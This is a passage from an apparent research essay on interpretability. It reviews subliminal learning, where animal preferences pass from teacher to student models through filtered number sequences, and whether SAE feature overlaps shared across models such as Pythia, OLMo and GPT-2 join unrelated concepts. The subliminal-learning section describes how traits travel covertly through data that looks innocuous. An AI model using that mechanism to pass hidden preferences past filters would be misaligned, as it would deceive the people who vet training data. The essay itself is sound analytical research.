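| Both different | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

For Pythia, "different data" means the same text in a different order, and for OLMo it means a different collection of text. Between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which differ in architecture, 14% of runs succeeded, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

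The traits therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly. In Pythia, changing both the initial weights and the data order reduced the median increase from 35.3 points to 0.8. In OLMo the drop was smaller, and sharing the training text helped transfer more than sharing the initial weights. If overlaps carry the traits, these results suggest that models share a small part of those overlaps and that both the seed and the text influence the rest.

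Some evidence suggests that simple associations between numbers and animals are involved. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often but in no meaningful order. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in OLMo must therefore lie in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

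The sharp drop between Pythia versions suggests that they differ by more than a rotation, which would contradict McCann's claim that retrained models are rotated copies of one another. Under plain gradient descent, an exactly rotated copy would learn from the teacher's numbers in the same way as the original. This reasoning is only approximate, because most language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each weight separately and so depend on the choice of axes.

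Other studies of subliminal learning are harder to connect to interference. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that favourable sentiment towards a person, place or religion passed from Gemma 3 12B to OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. These models were trained on answers to open-ended questions, filtered to remove references to the topic. Prose can convey an attitude in ways that a filter misses, so the sentiment could have passed without the models sharing any accidental overlaps. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-word probabilities, and a preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the animal words themselves. When the training used only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing animal names from the training signal eliminated almost all of the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

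Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did observe it with full training in Pythia-160M, so LoRA is not necessary, but the strength of the effect depends on the training method.

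Transfer was also often stronger in one direction than the other, sometimes considerably, even between models of the same size and design. Agreement between two interference patterns is the same whichever model is the teacher, so it can't explain that difference. Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on a preference and its ability to pick one up develop at different times during training. Weak transfer between two models may therefore mean that the student learns poorly from such data, even if many of the same features overlap in both.

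## Whether the shared overlaps join concepts that are really unrelated

If the features for "cat" and "dog" overlap in every language model, the overlap reflects what the words mean and how people use them, so thousands of such shared overlaps would not be surprising. It would be much more surprising if place names and programming data types overlapped across models without any link in meaning, spelling or use. The models would then share a way of organising concepts that people don't recognise. Gong and colleagues think many of the shared pairs they found are of this kind, so it matters how they decided which concepts are unrelated.

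### Two language models as judges

Gong and colleagues selected pairs of SAE features from Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small in which the cosine between the two directions was above 0.4 and the cosine between the two glosses was below 0.2. Each pair also had to resemble a pair in the other model, with a gloss similarity above 0.5. This left 459,229 pairs. The researchers then used two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, to classify whether the features in each pair were related, based on both glosses and the five texts that activated each feature most strongly.

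The instructions defined "related" loosely. For example, "boat" and "sand" qualified because both suggest a beach. Even so, only 27.7% of the pairs seemed related to at least one judge, and Gong and colleagues found most of the proposed links counterintuitive.

| | Pairs from Pythia-70M | Pairs from GPT-2-Small | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related according to DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
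| Related according to GPT-5-mini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 26.8% |
| Same answer from both | 80.3% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.22 | not reported |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two judges would reach by chance. It is low here because both judges usually answered "unrelated", so they would often have agreed by chance. They seem to differ mostly in strictness, because the overall figures imply that they agreed that about 8.6% of the pairs were related, which is nine-tenths of the pairs that DeepSeek-V3 called related.

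The published examples suggest that the judges accepted some weak relations and missed some real ones. GPT-5-mini linked prisons to statistics because texts about prisons often contain statistics, but so do texts about almost any social issue. Neither judge found a relation between a feature for "New Guinea" and one for file formats, but they may have missed that PNG is both an abbreviation for Papua New Guinea and an image format.

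Judges can also fail to find a link because there is none. They would give the same answers if the overlaps were accidental, or if the SAE had created them. Their failures therefore don't establish what Gong and colleagues infer from them on their conference slide, that language models learn many meaningful structures that remain implicit. To interpret the 27.7%, we would need to know how often the same judges find links between features that hardly overlap.

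Gong and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in a second test. They took 3,800 high-interference pairs (cosine above 0.4) and matched each with a pair from the same layer that had a cosine below 0.1 and about the same gloss similarity. They showed GPT-5-mini both pairs in random order and asked which was more related. It chose the high-interference pair 64.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.8–65.8%). That rate would also result if it recognised a link in 28.6% of the high-interference pairs and guessed on the rest (0.286 + 0.714/2).

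This is evidence against the claim that the features are unrelated. The glosses were about equally similar in both pairs, so many high-interference pairs must have had links that the gloss comparison missed. However, the choice test included pairs with a gloss similarity of up to 0.4, not 0.2. In a typical layer of Pythia-70M, 89.6% of all pairs fall below 0.4 and only 29.6% below 0.2. Links may be rarer among pairs below 0.2.

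Gong and colleagues leave testing on people for future work. *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence* used a method that might suit such tests. Participants saw three words, such as "green", "envy" and "unripe", and picked the one least similar to the other two. Researchers could show people two interfering features and a third that overlaps with neither. People who sensed no link would pick the third feature one time in three. A higher rate would reveal a link even if nobody could explain it.

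### How many matches chance would produce

The claim depends as much on the overlaps being shared as on the concepts being unrelated. Gong and colleagues report no estimate of how many of the 459,229 pairs would have a match in the other model by chance, and the number could be large.

The judges' percentages imply that about 375,000 of the pairs came from Pythia-70M and 84,000 from GPT-2-Small. If each pair had one counterpart, the two numbers would be equal, so many Pythia pairs must have matched the same GPT-2 pairs. If a gloss from one model has a 1% chance of being similar enough to a random gloss from the other, two pairs match with a probability of 2 × 0.01², or 0.02%, since the features can match in either order. A 1% chance is plausible, because about 10% of gloss pairs in that typical Pythia layer have a similarity above 0.4. With 84,000 GPT-2 pairs to match, a Pythia pair would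 then have about 17 matches by chance. If the chance per gloss were 0.1%, it would have an average of 0.17 matches.

This calculation assumes that both features need a similar gloss and that every layer is compared with every other, so the true number could be much lower. One could easily measure it by taking Pythia pairs with a cosine below 0.1 and counting how many have a counterpart among GPT-2-Small's interfering pairs. If the share is as high as it is for Pythia's interfering pairs, the matches are not evidence of a shared interference pattern.

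The large number of pairs is also less impressive than it looks, because a group of *n* features that all overlap with one another contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A single group of 960 features would be enough to produce about 460,000. Few features interfere strongly with others, so the pairs may come from a few such groups.

### One word with two meanings

Some of the links that GPT-5-mini did find are based on spelling rather than meaning. It linked playing cards to studies in economics because an economist is named Card, and the letters "acher" to research on the minimum wage because of an author named Wascher.

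Ait Hou and Hwa measured how strongly a shared word form affects a model's activations. They used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings, taken from sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared the neuron activations for four kinds of sentence pairs:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
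| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

Let $M$ be the average similarity of the activations in each cell. Their measure of the effect of word form is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}.$$

*R* is positive if sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. It was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, *R* fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word used with two meanings and 0.076 for two words with the same meaning.

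Part of this effect is unavoidable. A word enters the model as the same vector whatever its meaning, and models such as GPT-2 process text from left to right, so they can't use later clues. Of the SAE features active on an ambiguous word, 18–36% still responded about equally to both meanings. Increasing the dictionary for GPT-2 from 32,000 to 128,000 features hardly changed this share.

These percentages cover only features that were active on the tested words, so they don't show that up to a third of all SAE features are mixtures. They may also include features that aren't mixtures, since a feature that detects the word "bank" can respond to both meanings without combining two concepts. Still, word form offers a simple explanation for some shared overlaps. If a feature for lenders and a feature for riversides both respond partly to "bank", their directions could overlap in every model trained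 on English, even though their glosses have little in common.

Researchers could check for such cases by testing whether the tokens that most strongly activate each of two features share a string of letters. Since *R* falls with depth, these pairs should be most common in early layers.

### Unrecognised links in the training text

The pairs still unaccounted for have three main possible explanations: the training text contains links that nobody has noticed, the glosses or dictionaries are wrong, or the models have converged on a higher-order organisation.

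Gong and colleagues found that place names and data types interfere with each other in all five of their models. The two may be linked in text in ways that are easy to miss. Database definitions often list fields for a city or country next to types such as "string" and "integer", and Java is both an island and a programming language. Nobody has tested whether either link causes the overlap.

Both judges called another pair unrelated, a feature for "Beethoven" and one for expressions of frustration. Gong and colleagues suggest that the two are linked because Beethoven went deaf, so texts about him may often mention suffering. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the pair, and one could tell a similar story about many artists. A comparison with Mozart would be a fairer test. If the link comes from text, "Beethoven" should occur near words for frustration more often than "Mozart"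 does, and the Mozart feature should overlap less with the frustration feature.

The sign of the overlaps also suggests that the concepts are linked in text. In toy networks, features that never appear together tend to have negative cosines, but the pairs selected by Gong and colleagues all have a cosine above +0.4. Large positive overlaps are more typical of features that occur together, and Prieto and colleagues showed that interference between such features can improve the readout. This makes it less likely that place names and data types overlap merely because they seldom appear in the same passage.

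That argument is weaker because the cosines depend on the SAE's design as well as on the model. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M. Features that were often active together ended up nearly perpendicular when the encoder and decoder had to use the same directions, at a fixed length and without a bias, but tended towards positive overlap when the two could use different directions, as in most SAEs.

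Costa and Tolooshams also argue that a cosine alone is a poor measure of interference. They multiply three quantities:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both features are active together, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. A pair with a cosine of 0.4 that is active together on one token in a million has far less effect than a pair with a cosine of 0.1 that is active together on one in a hundred. At equal strengths, the second value is 2,500 times larger. Calculating $\pi_{ij}$ for the shared pairs would show directly whether "unrelated" features often occur together.

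Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that some SAE features in GPT-2-Small and Gemma-2-2B occur together in clusters that map out interpretable parts of the activation space. The effect was stronger in small SAEs.

If links in text explain the shared pairs, the two features in a pair should occur together, or in similar contexts, more often than features in matched pairs with low interference. Retraining a model on text without those contexts should also weaken the overlap. Removing only the sentences that contain both concepts might not be enough, since the circle of months remained when Karkada and colleagues did this.

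### Errors in glosses and dictionaries

Gong and colleagues selected pairs whose glosses looked unrelated, so errors in the glosses are more common in their sample than in a random one. Most features that overlap strongly have similar meanings. Imagine 1,000 such pairs, of which 950 are really related and 50 are not. If bad glosses made 10% of the related pairs look unrelated, those 95 pairs would be selected along with the 50 genuine cases, and about two-thirds of the selected pairs would be mistakes. The judges also read texts that activated the features, which would reveal some of these mistakes but probably not all.

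Neuronpedia describes feature 5132 in one SAE for GPT-2 as responding to "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". That description is clearly wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs in their data and responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". They conclude that it encodes word form, which seems doubtful, because a feature that responds to so many different words can't identify any of them. A few features this active and this badly described could overlap with hundreds of others and seem unrelated to most of them.

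An accurate description of a feature isn't enough evidence either. Heap and colleagues obtained sensible descriptions even for random networks, and sparse autoencoders can create false overlaps that recur across models.

If the shared pairs come from errors, most of the pairs should disappear when researchers write the glosses from a wider range of texts, train several SAEs per model, or change the number of active features. Many should also appear in dictionaries trained on artificial activations whose features have random directions. If the pairs come from links in the training text, they should remain after those changes. They should also be absent from the artificial data unless the SAE itself turns co-occurrence into overlap.

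### A higher-order organisation

It is also possible that the glosses are accurate but people lack the concept that connects the two features. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who knows little about thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction becomes more active when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so to them it seems to represent two unrelated things.

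Other researchers have proposed that overlap itself represents relations between concepts. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference. Interference would be incidental if marine biology and abstract algebra shared dimensions merely because they seldom occur together, and structural if the days of the week shared dimensions because a model has to represent their order.

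To illustrate structural interference, they place "rock", "paper" and "scissors" 120° apart in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to it. Each option overlaps only with the others in its own game. They study the matrix $F = WW^\top$, where the columns of *W* are the feature directions. Its eigenvalues here are 3/2 for the plane and 2 for the perpendicular axis, which together reveal a triangle and an opposite pair.

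Rotating the space or relabelling the features doesn't change these eigenvalues, so they help identify shapes but can't show which concepts overlap. A triangle doesn't imply that the features at its corners are related, since the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues formed triangles from independent features. Ivanov and colleagues worked out the full theory only for toy models, so it shows how overlap *could* represent relations, but not that language models use it that way.

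*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that networks use the same neurons to store which concepts are present and how they combine. For instance, "surprise" combined with "birthday" suggests joy, but combined with "diagnosis" it suggests anxiety. On this view, the overlaps that other researchers call interference help the network represent these combinations.

To test this, Claflin trained an SAE on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B together with an extra component that could use combinations of SAE features, including products of two features. Reconstruction error fell from 0.275 to 0.162. In an earlier version, Claflin changed the strength of one combination feature and measured the effect on four groups of words, which varied in formality and emotion. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (*p* = 0.027).

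This is weak evidence for the proposal. The extra component made up about a third of all parameters, so a lower error is not surprising. Most of the improvement also came from a part that only adds features together. The combination feature was one of 7,500, and Claflin had chosen it because it responded strongly to the experimental conditions. The overlaps between SAE directions stayed about as large as in an ordinary SAE. If they had stored relations that the new component now represented, one might expect them to shrink. Claflin studied only one model and lists comparison between models as future work.

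Every language model learns from text, so a shared higher-order organisation would also come from the statistics of text. It would be more systematic than a collection of separate links, in that a few hidden concepts, each comparable to entropy in the thermodynamics example, should explain many pairs. Researchers who identified such a concept from overlaps in two models should be able to predict which other features overlap in a third. If the overlaps also represent useful relations, removing them should make a model's predictions worse whenever the relation matters. No published experiment has tested either of these expectations on the shared pairs, whereas the word-form links and the misleading gloss are already examples of the more ordinary explanations.
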